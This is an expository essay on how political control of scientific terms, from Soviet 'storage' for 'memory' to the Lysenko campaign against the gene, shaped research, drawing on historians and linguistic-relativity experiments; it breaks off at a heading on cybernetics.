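# How political control of scientific vocabulary has shaped what researchers could imagine

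## What is control of a scientific vocabulary, and how could it limit what researchers imagine?

Soviet engineers in the early 1950s wrote "storage" instead of "memory" when describing computers. "Memory" suggested a comparison between machines and brains, which Soviet newspapers and journals were attacking as Western pseudo-science.

The substitution is a small example of vocabulary control, in which a government, party or church penalises some scientific terms or concepts and rewards others. Historians have studied the practice in the Soviet Union, where Party officials and rival scientists fought over words such as "gene" and "cybernetics". Interest in it has revived since 2025, when United States agencies began screening research grants for listed words. Political rules about wording also affect the AI systems that scientists now use to search, summarise and write. Much of the evidence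 offered for the common claim that a regime made certain ideas unthinkable would also fit a weaker claim.

### Three effects, and the evidence for each

A rule about words can affect science in three ways. It can change only the wording, so that researchers do the same work but describe it differently. It can change the research, so that they drop, add or reshape the questions they study. It can also leave people without the concept, because they were never taught it or never came across it.

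A historian who wants to establish a change of wording needs two descriptions of the same work, such as an internal report and a published paper, in which the method is unchanged. Testimony from someone who changed the words is even better evidence. *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War* (Gerovitch, 2001) quotes a Soviet scientist who explained that "storage" or "depot" would block the analogies between people and machines, and that "these words would still have the same meaning".

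Cancelled projects, rewritten research plans, moves to another field, and experiments that only colleagues abroad ran are evidence that research changed. The comparison with colleagues abroad matters because scientists also abandon questions for ordinary reasons. Gerovitch finds that the first Soviet computers were used for little beyond mathematical physics, and attributes this partly to ideology and partly to the military, which took nearly all the computing time. Blaming banned words alone would therefore overstate their effect.

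Loss of the concept is the hardest of the three to show, because a scientist who has never heard of an idea and one who keeps quiet about it both publish nothing about it. Self-censorship (leaving something out for fear of a penalty, without being ordered to) and relabelling (continuing disapproved work under an approved name) are both common and make it harder to tell whether an idea has been lost. So the historian has to look at people who trained during the ban: what their textbooks and lectures contained, whether their private letters mention the idea, and whether they took it up at once when the ban ended or had to learn it from the beginning.

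The effects can also follow one another. An engineer who writes "storage" in 1952 knows which comparison he is avoiding, but his student, who has only ever read "storage", may not.

### Theories of how words bear on thought

The best-known account of a lost concept is the appendix to George Orwell's novel *Nineteen Eighty-Four* (1949), which describes Newspeak, the official language of a one-party state. Its designers shrink the dictionary and strip the surviving words of unwanted meanings. "Free" remains, but a speaker can use it only in sentences such as one about a dog that is free from lice. Once everybody has forgotten the older English, Orwell writes, a heretical thought should be literally unthinkable, "at least so far as thought is dependent on words". Whether controlling vocabulary can limit what researchers imagine therefore depends on how far thought depends on words. Orwell also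 assumes that nobody remembers the old language or can still read its books, which is a strong assumption for a country whose scientists read foreign journals.

In *Genesis and Development of a Scientific Fact* (1935), the Polish physician and bacteriologist Ludwik Fleck described science as the work of thought collectives, groups whose members exchange ideas and come to share a style of thinking that trains them to perceive some things and overlook others. A beginner at the microscope sees a blur, and learns to see bacteria by working beside people who already do. Fleck also noticed that some terms turn into slogans. Readers who see "vitalism" or "materialism" in a text judge its writer a friend or an enemy before they weigh the argument. If Fleck is right, a government would harm a concept much more by breaking up the group that works with it than by banning only the word.

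Thomas Kuhn, the American historian of science who wrote *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962), spent his last years studying what he called the lexicon of a science, the structured set of terms its members share for kinds of things. They learn these terms in clusters, by applying them to examples, so the meaning of each depends on its contrast with the others. Astronomers before Copernicus counted the Sun and the Moon as planets, but not the Earth. With that use of "planet", they could not express what Copernicus meant when he said that the planets go round the Sun. Kuhn thought a person could learn a second lexicon much as one learns a second language, as historians of science do in their work.

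Punishing the use of one scientific term also makes related terms harder to use. A biologist who may not speak of genes will soon have trouble with mutation and dominance. Researchers can reverse this loss if they still have access to the old books or to colleagues abroad.

Fleck and Kuhn wrote about trained specialists, but linguistic relativity, a thesis usually associated with the American linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, concerns everybody. Its strong version holds that people's language determines which concepts they can have, while its weak version holds that language makes some distinctions easier to notice, remember and pass on. Orwell's Newspeak could work only if something like the strong version were true, and psychologists have found ways to test the strong version.

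### Blue squares and spools of thread

Russian has no single word for blue, so speakers must choose between *goluboy* for lighter shades and *siniy* for darker ones. In *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*, Winawer, Witthoft and colleagues (2007) tested whether having to make this choice affects how fast people tell blues apart. They made 20 shades running from light to dark and showed participants three squares at a time, one above the other two. Participants pressed a key to show which lower square matched the upper one, and all three squares stayed in view until they answered. The team recruited 26 Russian speakers and 24 English speakers and analysed data from 21 of each.

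When matching closely similar shades, the Russian speakers took 1,164 milliseconds if the wrong square lay across the boundary between *siniy* (dark blue) and *goluboy* (light blue), and 1,288 if it lay on the same side, an advantage of 124 milliseconds. English speakers took 900 and 914, a difference small enough to be chance. The Russian advantage disappeared when participants silently rehearsed an eight-digit number while matching colours, which occupied the verbal part of the mind. It remained at roughly 110 milliseconds when they instead remembered a pattern of shaded squares, a task of similar difficulty without words. The two Russian words therefore had their effect during the task and had not permanently changed the speakers' eyesight. When asked to divide the same shades into light and dark blue, the English speakers drew the line in almost the same place as the Russians, so they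 could make the distinction but did not habitually use it.

Even the speed advantage, about an eighth of a second, is in doubt. In *Russian blues reveal the limits of language influencing colour discrimination*, Martinovic, Paramei and MacInnes (2020) repeated the task with more trials for each pair of colours. They found no advantage at the *siniy*/*goluboy* boundary, though Russian speakers did show one between *goluboy* and green. They point out that the 2007 study had only four trials per pair and averaged across shades, and that dark blues on a light background take longer to tell apart whatever they are called. Their own test differed from the original in that their monitor could display only 15 of the 20 shades, and most of their Russian speakers came from the Baltic states and spoke three languages.

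Number is a better test because one language has no words for exact numbers. In *Number as a cognitive technology*, Frank, Everett and colleagues (2008) worked with the Pirahã, a hunter-gatherer people of the Brazilian Amazon. They first checked the vocabulary by asking speakers to describe a collection of spools of thread. When the collection grew from one spool to ten, everybody used *hói* for a single spool, as if it meant "one". When it shrank from ten to one, speakers used *hói* for as many as six. The word means something like "few", and the researchers found no expression for any exact quantity.

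Fourteen adults then tried to match sets of spools by laying out the same number of balloons. They got 54 of 56 trials right when the spools were in a visible row and 50 of 56 when they were in irregular clusters. When the experimenter hid the row behind a folder, they got only 24 of 56. When the spools were dropped one by one into an opaque cup, nine participants got 12 of 36. Frank and colleagues conclude that number words are a technology for keeping track of an exact quantity when it is out of sight, and that they do not create the idea of one.

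An earlier study by the psychologist Peter Gordon found that the Pirahã made errors even when the objects to be matched were in plain view. Frank's team suspects that Gordon's objects, AA batteries on an uneven surface, rolled about. The team also concedes that a person can pass its easy test by putting one balloon beside each spool, without any idea of the total. The result therefore shows that the Pirahã know one more or one fewer spoils a match, but it does not show that they can think of seven. *Linguistic Relativity and Numeric Cognition*, a review of three Pirahã studies, draws the stronger conclusion that language is fundamental to recognising exact quantities above three.

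More recent work looks at individuals rather than whole languages. In *Numerical cognition in speakers of an Amazonian language with exactly twenty number words*, da Silva Sinha, Sabino and colleagues (2026) tested 12 speakers of Awetý, another language of Brazil, and found that they did as well as 12 Portuguese speakers on non-verbal tasks up to twenty. They also discuss a study of the Tsimane' of Bolivia, whose language has words for numbers well beyond forty, though not everyone counts that far. In the harder tasks, people who could count only to about twenty estimated larger quantities, so the language's higher number words did not help people who had not learned them.

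This evidence counts against the idea that people cannot think what they cannot name. It gives decent support to a more modest claim, that words help people remember, compare and pass on what they have thought. That may be serious enough for science. Research is more like the task with the spools hidden in the cup than the one with the spools on the table, because it depends on people who may never meet keeping track, over years, of things nobody can see. Still, these experiments differ greatly from a political ban. The Pirahã never had number words, whereas a geneticist whom the Party forbids to say "gene" still knows the word. Her students are most at risk of losing the concept.

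### The Soviet setting

A government that wants to get rid of an idea has to work on the people and institutions that pass it on, and the Soviet Communist Party had great power over both. The Academy of Sciences ran the country's leading research institutes. Scholars sat on its governing bodies and elected its members, but the Party's Central Committee supervised it through its propaganda department, Agitprop, which had a science section. The Central Committee's Secretariat could appoint and remove officials and directors. The institutes also had Party organisations and held seminars that sound compulsory. Gerovitch reports, for instance, that mathematicians in Moscow met in March 1954 to discuss whether the introduction to a survey of their subject should play down the Americans.

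Kojevnikov (2020), in *Games of Stalinist Democracy*, describes a rough division of labour in which scholars were the recognised experts on specific problems, while Soviet politicians had a right and a duty to intervene in philosophical interpretation. Vocabulary therefore mattered, because a scientist who described a rival's theory in philosophical terms moved the dispute into an area where the Party could act as judge.

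The terms came from dialectical materialism, the official philosophy, which held that matter is primary and develops through conflict between opposites. "Idealism" was the charge that a theory puts ideas or mathematics before matter, and it was applied loosely. Šekrst and Skansi (2023), in *Newspeak and Cyberspeak*, recount that logical or mathematical theories about infinity were likely to attract it, because only finite things were considered material. Sof'ia Ianovskaia, who worked on the Russian translation of a standard logic textbook, published a letter admitting to "idealistic confusion". "Formalism" began as an ordinary name for the mathematician David Hilbert's approach to the foundations of mathematics. In 1930 it became an accusation in a dispute among Marxist philosophers. By 1936 *Pravda*, the Party newspaper, was using it against an opera by Shostakovich, and linguists were accused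 of it too.

Gerovitch's *From Newspeak to Cyberspeak* (2002) uses Orwell's word "newspeak" for the ideological language of Soviet public life and science, in which terms carried a built-in judgment. A foreign agent was a "spy" and a Soviet one a "patriot"; "Marxism" was always good and "metaphysics" always bad. The name can mislead, because Orwell's invented language works by removing words and the Soviet one mostly did not, which makes Fleck's slogans a closer comparison. Soviet speakers used "formalism" constantly, for example, and its meaning was loose enough for Šekrst and Skansi to describe skilful users as negotiating what the state would permit.

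Between 1947 and 1951 the Party staged five discussions that it later counted as ideological successes in the sciences. In the first, which set the pattern, the Central Committee summoned philosophers in June 1947 to criticise a history of Western philosophy by Georgii Aleksandrov, the head of Agitprop and their superior. Andrei Zhdanov, the Politburo member responsible for ideology, presided and told them little more than to speak freely. Nearly fifty spoke, over more than a week. Several knew that Stalin disliked the book but had to guess why. Zhdanov then summed up, and Aleksandrov repented. In September the Secretariat demoted Aleksandrov to director of the Institute of Philosophy, which put him in charge of his critics.

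Kojevnikov reads these events as rituals of the Party's internal life that scholars now had to perform. A *diskussiia*, or disputation, allowed open disagreement only until the authorities settled the matter. "Criticism and self-criticism" required the person under attack to accept blame in the right tone. These fairly fixed rules could produce different results. Biology came next, in August 1948, when the agronomist Trofim Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had approved his attack on genetics. The result in linguistics, in 1950, was the opposite. The official doctrine of Nikolai Marr, who taught that languages pass through stages matching the development of society, had a near-monopoly until *Pravda* opened a debate in May. Stalin wrote against Marr's doctrine in June, and the comparative method that linguists used abroad returned to favour. In July the pupils of the physiologist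 Ivan Pavlov fought over which of them was most faithful to him and should run his institutes. The last discussion, in November 1951, was a closed meeting on a textbook of political economy. It apparently reached no resolution, though Stalin drew on it for a book.

Biology has become the standard example, but Kojevnikov argues that it is a poor guide to the rest. In his judgment, dozens of such meetings had confusing effects on scholarship, which were sometimes negative, more positive in linguistics, and in many cases largely irrelevant. The historian Lewis Siegelbaum, in *Triumph of T. D. Lysenko*, stresses that the experts could not know in advance which faction would win.

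### From a banned word to lost research

The consequences came by several routes, which tend to have different effects. Dismissal is the most direct. After August 1948 the Secretariat replaced a dozen directors of agricultural institutes and biology departments, and the Ministry of Higher Education removed over a hundred professors. This changes research immediately, because a geneticist without a laboratory still has the concept but can't do the experiments. Funding works in the same way but less visibly. In the Soviet system the money came with the institutes, which helps explain why Pavlov's pupils fought so hard over his.

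Control of teaching and textbooks works more slowly, and it affects people who have not yet learned the idea. Biology departments rewrote their courses after 1948. In the summer of 1949, while Marr's followers still had the upper hand, the ministry ordered changes to the linguistics curriculum and the Academy corrected its institutes' research plans. That arrangement lasted about a year. Had it lasted a generation, it could have produced linguists who had never learned the comparative method. Officials also proposed removing some biology books from public libraries, but the Secretariat refused, so some of the old vocabulary stayed on the shelves.

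Censorship and translation determine which foreign ideas reach readers. Norbert Wiener's *Cybernetics*, the American book that popularised the comparison between brains and computers, appeared in Russian ten years after the original. Gerovitch found that only a handful of English copies circulated in the meantime, among control engineers and computer specialists. Most of their colleagues encountered its ideas, if at all, through articles denouncing them.

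Scientists may avoid a term out of fear even when no decree bans it. In 1951 a colleague advised Sergei Lebedev, who designed the first Soviet stored-program computer, to avoid the phrase "logical operations" because logic was a matter for philosophers. The uncertainty of the discussions must have made such caution more attractive, though caution did not always help. Linguists had long paid ritual respect to Marr in their wording while pursuing other ideas in their research. The discussion campaign ended this compromise, as Marr's defenders pressed their colleagues to abandon principles they considered wrong in deeds as well as in words. When Stalin rejected Marr's doctrine a year or so later, the defenders lost their administrative posts.

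## What happened to Soviet biology when the gene was condemned?

Soviet linguists regained the comparative method in 1950. Geneticists had lost their own theory in 1948, and most could not teach it freely until the mid-1960s. All three effects of vocabulary control appear in biology, but they are hard to separate from the effects of the arrests and dismissals that accompanied it.

### The gene and what replaced it

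Around 1930, geneticists used the word "gene" to mean a material unit of heredity with a fixed place on a chromosome, one of the thread-like bodies in a cell's nucleus. Nobody yet knew what genes were made of, and geneticists had arrived at the idea largely by counting traits in successive generations. In the mid-nineteenth century Gregor Mendel, a monk in Moravia, crossed tall peas with short ones and got only tall plants, yet about a quarter of the next generation was short. Whatever made a pea short had passed through tall plants unaltered. Thomas Hunt Morgan's group in New York later noticed that fruit flies usually inherit some traits together, and proposed that the genes for those traits lay close together on one chromosome. Genes occasionally change, or mutate, and Hermann Muller, who had worked with Morgan, found in 1926 that X-rays make mutations more frequent. Which mutations occur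 does not depend on what the plant or animal needs.

The older rival was Lamarckism, the view that organisms pass on characters they acquire during life. The German zoologist August Weismann had rejected this view, arguing that the hereditary material is separate from the rest of the body, so changes to the body do not reach it. Sheehan (1978) recounts that Soviet biologists debated the two positions through the 1920s, when there was something of a Lamarckian revival.

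Geneticists did well in the Soviet Union in those years. Muller and Calvin Bridges came to work in the USSR, and Theodosius Dobzhansky went to the United States (Borinskaya, Ermolaev and Kolchinsky 2019, *Lysenkoism Against Genetics*). Nikolai Vavilov travelled to about fifty countries to build a seed collection for plant breeders, and in 1929 became the first president of the Lenin Academy of Agricultural Sciences (hereafter the Agricultural Academy). More than 2,000 people attended that year's national congress of geneticists and breeders. Sergei Chetverikov worked out how mutations spread and lie hidden in wild populations, linking Mendel's genetics to Darwin's natural selection. *History of Soviet Genetics* dates this work to 1926 and records that the police later arrested him. The arrest came in 1929, before Trofim Lysenko had any power.

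Lysenko, a peasant's son who worked at an agricultural station in Azerbaijan, started with a practical technique called vernalization. Winter wheat needs a spell of cold before it will flower, but a farmer who chills the damp seed first can sow it in spring. Botanists had known this since the nineteenth century and had not found that it raised yields, but Lysenko promised that it would. The government had just forced the peasants into collective farms, harvests were collapsing, and in 1931 officials ordered vernalization into general use before anyone had tested it properly. Lysenko also offered new crop varieties in two or three years, compared with the four or five that geneticists proposed.

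As his career advanced, Lysenko came to treat heredity as a property of the whole living body, roughly the way it requires certain conditions and responds to them. Changing the conditions at the right moment would therefore change the heredity too. According to deJong-Lambert and Krementsov's *The Lysenko Controversy as a Global Phenomenon, Volume 1* (2017), he held that chilling could permanently turn a winter wheat into a spring wheat, and that grafting one plant onto another produced a hybrid whose mixed characters its offspring would inherit. Geneticists expected the descendants of chilled winter wheat to be winter wheat. Isaak Prezent, a Marxist philosopher who joined Lysenko in the early 1930s, helped him connect these ideas with Darwin and with Party doctrine. The two men named the result Michurinist biology, after Ivan Michurin, a popular breeder of fruit trees who had died in 1935.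 The historian Rispoli considers their partnership crucial to Lysenko's change from plant breeder to political force.

Very few words disappeared from Soviet biology. Lysenko went on speaking of heredity and ran an Institute of Genetics. In his 1948 address, published in English as *Soviet Biology* (Lysenko, 1950), he said, "We recognise the chromosomes. We do not deny their presence." But he rejected the claim that chromosomes carry heredity, along with the arithmetic behind it. In Mendelian genetics, mutation, the sorting of chromosomes and the meeting of egg and pollen are all matters of chance, and Lysenko declared that "science is the enemy of chance". He added that physics and chemistry had already got rid of chance, although quantum mechanics had made it part of physics two decades earlier. A biologist who accepted Lysenko's view could still say "chromosome" but had no use for Mendel's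 ratios, which were the best reason for believing in genes.

### Attacks, arrests and a revival

The Agricultural Academy held a week-long public discussion of genetics in December 1936. Lysenko's side called genetics foreign, idealistic, bourgeois, racist, fascist and useless in practice. The charge of racism had some basis, since some geneticists had promoted eugenics, the improvement of human populations by selective breeding, which the Soviet government had banned in 1930. Geneticists answered in the same vocabulary. They argued that the gene was material and their science therefore materialist, and pointed to their own campaign against racist uses of genetics. deJong-Lambert and Krementsov judge the outcome mixed. The Academy gave geneticists considerable new money, but the Politburo postponed the international genetics congress due to meet in Moscow in 1937, and foreign geneticists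 moved it to Edinburgh.

A second debate followed in October 1939, with Party philosophers as judges. The Soviet Union had signed a pact with Germany two months earlier, so Lysenko stopped calling genetics a fascist science and his opponents said less about the antifascism of their British and American colleagues, although nothing in the study of heredity had changed. The philosophers rebuked Lysenko for using his administrative power against opponents but endorsed his complaint that genetics was impractical.

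Between 1936 and 1938 the police shot twelve of the Agricultural Academy's 52 academicians on false charges, and Lysenko became its president. In June 1939 he and Prezent complained to Vyacheslav Molotov, the head of government, that Vavilov was trying to create the impression that the state persecuted science. The police arrested Vavilov in 1940, and he died of starvation in prison early in 1943. Borinskaya and colleagues count at least ten leading researchers from his former institute who were shot or died in prison, twelve who survived years of prison or exile, and more than 26 whom the new director dismissed. They add that nobody has exact figures for geneticists as a group. The purge also killed many people who had no part in the dispute over genetics, so these deaths cannot safely be attributed to the dispute alone, even where Lysenko had denounced the victim.

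Genetics survived all this. University and school teachers went on teaching it, and after the war its supporters nearly gained the advantage over Lysenko. Anton Zhebrak, a wheat geneticist who worked in the Central Committee apparatus, asked British and American colleagues to open a "second front" against him. Dobzhansky translated Lysenko's book on heredity so they could judge it themselves, and Western scientists published more than a dozen critical reviews and articles. During that campaign the geneticists coined a label of their own, "Lysenkoism". The Academy of Sciences elected the geneticist Nikolai Dubinin, and he and Zhebrak began planning a new institute.

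The foreign allies became a liability in the summer of 1947, when Soviet policy turned from cooperation with the West to confrontation. *Pravda* attacked Zhebrak for believing that Soviet and foreign science were one. "It turns out that there is a so-called pure science for Zhebrak," the paper complained, as translated in Time's *Renegade Russian*.

### Stalin edits a speech

In April 1948, Lysenko's position was still weak enough for a Party official to criticise him in a lecture. The official was Yuri Zhdanov, the 29-year-old head of the Central Committee's science section and the son of Andrei Zhdanov, and he stressed that he spoke for himself. In *Stalin och Lysenko* (2003), the biologist and dissident Zhores Medvedev reconstructs what happened next from memoirs and archives. Lysenko complained to Stalin and offered his resignation. In May, Stalin told the Politburo that the Party had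 no room for personal opinions, and turned down a plan to settle the matter at a Party meeting. He wanted Lysenko to deliver a report to scientists instead, and corrected the draft by hand.

In the early 1990s, two historians found the typescript of Lysenko's 1948 speech in the archives, with Stalin's corrections. Stalin had struck "Soviet" from the title, leaving "On the situation in biological science". He cut a section on the false foundations of "bourgeois biology", and wrote beside the claim that all science has a class basis: "Ha, ha, ha … and mathematics? And Darwin?" He changed a "bourgeois" world view to an "idealistic" one, and "bourgeois genetics" to "reactionary genetics". He also added a passage saying that the Lamarckians had been nearer the truth than the Weismannists, who had sunk into mysticism.

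Medvedev reads the changes as a break with the doctrine of the 1920s and 1930s that each class has its own science, and connects them with the atomic bomb, which had impressed Stalin with what Western physicists could do. The new wording made the charge easier to apply, since a professor from a peasant family could hardly be called bourgeois but anyone could be called an idealist. It made little practical difference to the geneticists, and lower officials seem to have missed the distinction. A resolution of 26 August by the Presidium of the USSR Academy of Sciences, *Party Control of Science* (1948), condemned a "reactionary, idealistic" movement in one paragraph and a "reactionary bourgeois" one in another.

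Stalin also helped shape the lasting label for genetics. Beside a passage against Morgan and the Danish botanist Wilhelm Johannsen, who had coined the word "gene", he wrote "And Weismann?", and Lysenko's team added a dozen paragraphs about Weismann. The label "Weismannism-Mendelism-Morganism", whose order varied, recast experimental results on peas and flies as loyalty to a German, a monk and an American. People could now be accused of being Mendelist-Morganists, much as they could be accused of being Trotskyists, and they could not clear themselves by repeating an experiment.

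Lysenko had written to Stalin in October 1947, and Stalin had replied that Michurin's view was the only scientific one, that Weismannists did not merit long discussion and that the future belonged to Michurin. Near the end of his address, Lysenko repeated these three points almost word for word as what "Soviet biologists hold", and the scientists listening could not have known that he was quoting Stalin.

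About 700 people attended the session, which ran from 31 July to 7 August 1948. Of 56 speakers, eight defended genetics or at least the freedom to pursue it. Joseph Rapoport, who studied how chemicals cause mutations, said that biologists were close to understanding the nature of genes. Others warned that a ban would damage farming, or noted that farmers had sown millions of hectares with wheat and rye bred by geneticists. In closing, Lysenko announced that the Central Committee had approved his report. According to Medvedev, this was untrue, and Stalin had told him to say it. Three of the eight recanted at the session and four did so later. Rapoport refused, and the Party expelled him.

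Yuri Zhdanov also had to apologise. In *Zhdanov Letter to the Central Committee*, he told Stalin that he had wrongly looked for "the rational seed" in the Weismannists' views. He called his own criticism of them "objectivist", a term that treated giving an opponent a fair hearing as an error. His father had brought the same charge against Aleksandrov in 1947 for criticising Western thinkers too mildly.

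### Posts, laboratories, textbooks

Sergei Kaftanov, the minister of higher education, signed the main order on 23 August, which required university heads to dismiss everyone who had "actively fought against Michurinists". Vladimir Strunnikov, who headed an Academy commission on the history of Soviet genetics, counted 127 teachers who lost their jobs that autumn, 66 of them professors, though some accounts put the number of professors at over a hundred. Prezent took over biology at Moscow University and a department in Leningrad. Three scientists, Konstantin Murashinskii, Aleksandr Promptov and Dmitrii Sabinin, killed themselves, the last of them in 1951.

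The evidence supports no more than the claim that several thousand biologists lost or changed their posts after the session. The closest thing to a count is a remark by Strunnikov, quoted by Borinskaya and colleagues, that "several thousands" were dismissed, demoted or removed from leadership. He includes people who kept a lesser job and does not mention prison. Most of the well-documented arrests of geneticists date from before the war. Popular accounts often say that more than 3,000 biologists were dismissed or imprisoned, usually citing Vadim Birstein's book *The Perversion of Knowledge*. That number cannot be traced to a count, and may be only a more exact-sounding version of "several thousands."

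The Academy of Sciences reorganised its laboratories in a decree of 26 August, *Michurinist Biology* (1948). The Presidium abolished Dubinin's laboratory of cytogenetics, the study of chromosomes, and closed two others. It removed the evolutionist Ivan Schmalhausen from his institute and ordered staff to revise the research plans for 1948 to 1950, the publishing plans and graduate training. Elsewhere, officials destroyed mutant strains, the plants and animals with known mutations that geneticists breed from. These losses directly changed research, since a geneticist without his flies could not repeat his own experiments even in private.

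The harm spread to neighbouring subjects. In 1950 official meetings honoured Olga Lepeshinskaia, who claimed to have watched cells form out of unstructured living matter, and Gevork Bosh'ian, who claimed that viruses turn into bacteria. Biologists had considered it settled for most of a century that cells come only from other cells, but without the chromosome theory they had lost one of the strongest reasons for insisting on it.

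Changes in teaching put the concept of the gene at risk of being lost. The ministry withdrew and destroyed several biology textbooks, including Schmalhausen's on Darwinism, and no new Soviet genetics textbook appeared until 1963. Censors had already cut scientists off from most Western journals. A student who entered an agricultural college in 1949 could graduate, teach and train other students without ever working through one of Mendel's crosses.

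Soviet students learned little genetics, but they knew that some people believed in the gene because they were taught it as an error they had to refute. *Stalinist genetics*, a thesis on Lysenko's rhetoric, argues that he could define his science only against Mendelism, and that the language he chose also gave geneticists grounds on which to defend themselves. By the end of August 1948, the state had printed 200,000 copies of the session's verbatim record, VASKhNIL's *О положении в биологической науке* (1948), including the geneticists' speeches, which Orwell's censors would have left out.

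Genetics returned faster where there were still people who could teach it. At Leningrad University, two defenders of genetics ran the biology faculty from 1953 to 1955 and took back people whom Prezent had driven out. Mikhail Navashin, who had worked in the United States in the 1920s, began lecturing on genetics there in 1955, and Mikhail Lobashev, whom the university had dismissed in 1948, wrote the textbook of 1963. Genetics teaching in Leningrad was interrupted for about seven years, and men trained before the ban revived it. Agricultural colleges had far fewer such teachers, and Michurinists ran many departments there long after 1964. If a generation anywhere lost the concept of the gene, it was probably among the graduates of these colleges.

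### Work that went on

Wheat breeding is the best evidence that some genetic research continued in the Soviet Union after the gene was condemned, although Siegelbaum writes in *Lysenkoism in Biology* that all of it stopped until the mid-1960s. Pavel Luk'ianenko, a former student of Vavilov's, had used genetic methods to breed a high-yielding wheat that resisted rust, a fungal disease. He told the August session that he had worked on Michurinist principles, and he continued breeding. The historian Mark Tauger traces his work to the semi-dwarf wheats, short plants that can carry heavy ears without falling over, and treats them as the start of a Soviet green revolution. deJong-Lambert and Krementsov conclude that the campaign against genetics was less complete than historians had thought.

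This was relabelling, and it had limits. A breeder can describe crossing two varieties, sowing the offspring and keeping the best plants without using the word "gene", and Michurin had been famous for his crosses. Luk'ianenko's results show that Soviet breeding remained competent in places, but not that anyone could study the gene itself under a Michurinist name.

Researchers needed protection to study genes. Physicists had it because the state wanted their weapons, and in 1955 several of the best known, including Lev Landau and Igor Tamm, joined some 300 scientists in a letter asking the Party to end Lysenko's domination of biology. Lysenko lost the presidency of the Agricultural Academy but remained Nikita Khrushchev's adviser. In 1956 and 1957, genetics laboratories opened inside physics institutes of the Academy of Sciences, and the Academy founded an Institute of Cytology and Genetics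 in Novosibirsk. Geneticists could justify working in physics institutes by studying radiation, since Muller's work on X-rays had made mutation a subject for physicists too. A few years later, some of these geneticists were using the language of cybernetics to describe genes as hereditary information.

Self-censorship is harder to document. In Soviet-annexed Lithuania, former university and Academy staff remembered the campaign as mild. They recalled that their chiefs criticised a few colleagues as a formality and that some researchers and students shifted their topics slightly. Blažytė-Baužienė (2010), in *Lysenkizmas ir Lietuva*, is wary of these memoirs. A changed thesis topic would have seemed hardly worth mentioning beside the arrests and mass deportations of 1948 and 1949.

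### The same doctrine abroad

After 1948 most Eastern Bloc governments required universities to teach Michurinist biology, often from Soviet textbooks. The vocabulary was much the same everywhere, but governments differed in how severely they punished people who rejected it.

East Germany adopted Lysenko's vocabulary but few of the Soviet penalties for rejecting it, and research there hardly suffered. Some universities taught his doctrine, and schoolbooks included it into the 1960s. But Borinskaya and colleagues name Georg Schneider, who looked for the inheritance of acquired traits in salamanders, as almost the only researcher who tried to prove it. The geneticist Hans Stubbe opposed the doctrine, and biologists could still visit colleagues in West Berlin.

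The Polish authorities forbade the geneticist Wacław Gajewski any contact with students but let him continue his research. Had the ban lasted, Poland would have lost its next generation of geneticists, though not the existing one. Articles in favour of Michurinist biology disappeared from the Polish press after 1956, and in 1958 Gajewski founded a genetics department at the University of Warsaw. The Czechoslovak authorities were harsher. Jaroslav Kříženecký, who had criticised Lysenko in lectures, lost his university post in 1949 and went to prison in 1958, although by then most Czechoslovak biologists thought poorly of Lysenko's doctrine.

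Chinese universities excluded Mendelian genetics from the early 1950s until 1956, when a symposium at Qingdao allowed both Mendelians and Lysenko's followers to speak. Tan Jiazhen, a geneticist who had taken his doctorate in Morgan's division at the California Institute of Technology, said there that "since [the] USSR started to criticize Lysenko, we have dared to criticize him too". He was describing self-censorship, since he had known Mendelian theory all along. Lysenko's followers remained influential for some years, and scientists of every school soon faced a new wave of persecution.

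In Japan, where nobody imposed Lysenko's ideas, biologists still discussed them seriously until the mid-1950s, partly out of hostility to the American occupation and partly because genetics was weak there and the promised harvests were attractive. Some of the doctrine's appeal in other countries may also have been genuine, so historians should not assume that every Michurinist article of the time was written out of fear.

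### What historians disagree about

The traditional explanation is ideological. The American botanist Conway Zirkle, who collected the documents of 1948 in *Death of a Science in Russia*, traced Lysenko's ideas to Marxism, which he thought had always leaned towards Lamarck. David Joravsky's *The Lysenko Affair* (1970) found no real connection between Lamarckism and Communist ideas about human beings, although it is often grouped with Zirkle's books as the standard account of ideology triumphing over science. Joravsky blamed officials who faced a ruined countryside, could not admit what had ruined it, and accepted promised harvests as proof of Lysenko's claims.

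Krementsov gives the scientists a larger role. In his account, geneticists and Lysenko's followers competed for the same patrons, and both learned to speak the patrons' language. He attributes both the geneticists' lead in 1946 and their defeat in 1948 to their ties to foreign allies. Kojevnikov (1998), in *Rituals of Stalinist Culture at Work*, adds that critics of the Soviet system made Lysenko famous because his case suited them best.

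Borinskaya and colleagues doubt that the geneticists ever came so close to winning. They think Lysenko was bound to win, since Stalin shared his Lamarckian beliefs and needed someone to blame for the famine of 1946 and 1947, in which some two million people died. The corrected typescript supports their account of the summer of 1948, because Stalin added his own paragraph on Lamarck, which went beyond choosing a faction. Their account explains less well why he left Lysenko's critics alone for almost three years after the war. Krementsov's explanation, the Cold War, fits that period better.

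How Lysenkoism ended is also disputed. In the usual story, Lysenko fell with Khrushchev in October 1964 and genetics returned to the curriculum soon after. Gordin (2018), in *Lysenko unemployed*, argues against this tale of rise and fall, and points out that a state that drops a theory still has to dismantle the institutions built on it. Much of what happened after 1964 supports Gordin. Pavel Lobanov, who had chaired the August session, was president of the Agricultural Academy from 1965 to 1978. At the end of 1968 a publisher had a biography of Vavilov ready that described in detail Lysenko's part in his fate. According to *Lysenkoites raise their heads* (1969), in the samizdat bulletin Chronicle of Current Events, the whole edition was destroyed after a telephone call from above. Although genetics could be taught by then, it remained unsafe until roughly the mid-1980s to publish an account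 of how it had been banned.

### How much of the harm came from words?

For twelve years the labels did little by themselves. Lysenko's side had nearly all of its 1948 vocabulary in print from 1936, but genetics continued. The philosopher Zinovii Beletsky (1948) complained to the session that biologists at Moscow University had been holding regular meetings against Lysenko for a decade. The arrests did more damage, above all at Vavilov's institute, but genetics survived them too. It ended only when an administrative order closed laboratories and changed who could teach.

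The Academy of Sciences and the universities offer something close to a controlled comparison. The Academy's president, Sergei Vavilov, a physicist and Nikolai's brother, promised in public that "reactionary-idealistic biology" would be eliminated, but wrote in his diary that everything was "so sad and shameful". The authorities let him carry out the purge internally. Academy officials used the same words as the ministry's, but they decided on the dismissals themselves, and the Academy lost fewer people than the universities did.

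Even so, the dismissals depended on the vocabulary. Kaftanov's order would have been meaningless without an agreed term for the people it targeted, and the labels allowed a rector who knew no biology to apply it. They also determined which research could continue under an approved formula. Luk'ianenko credited Michurin and went back to breeding wheat. Rapoport studied the mutation of genes, and Michurinist biology had no name under which he could have continued that work. He did not work as a scientist again for ten years.

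## What did the Soviet campaign against cybernetics remove from computing?

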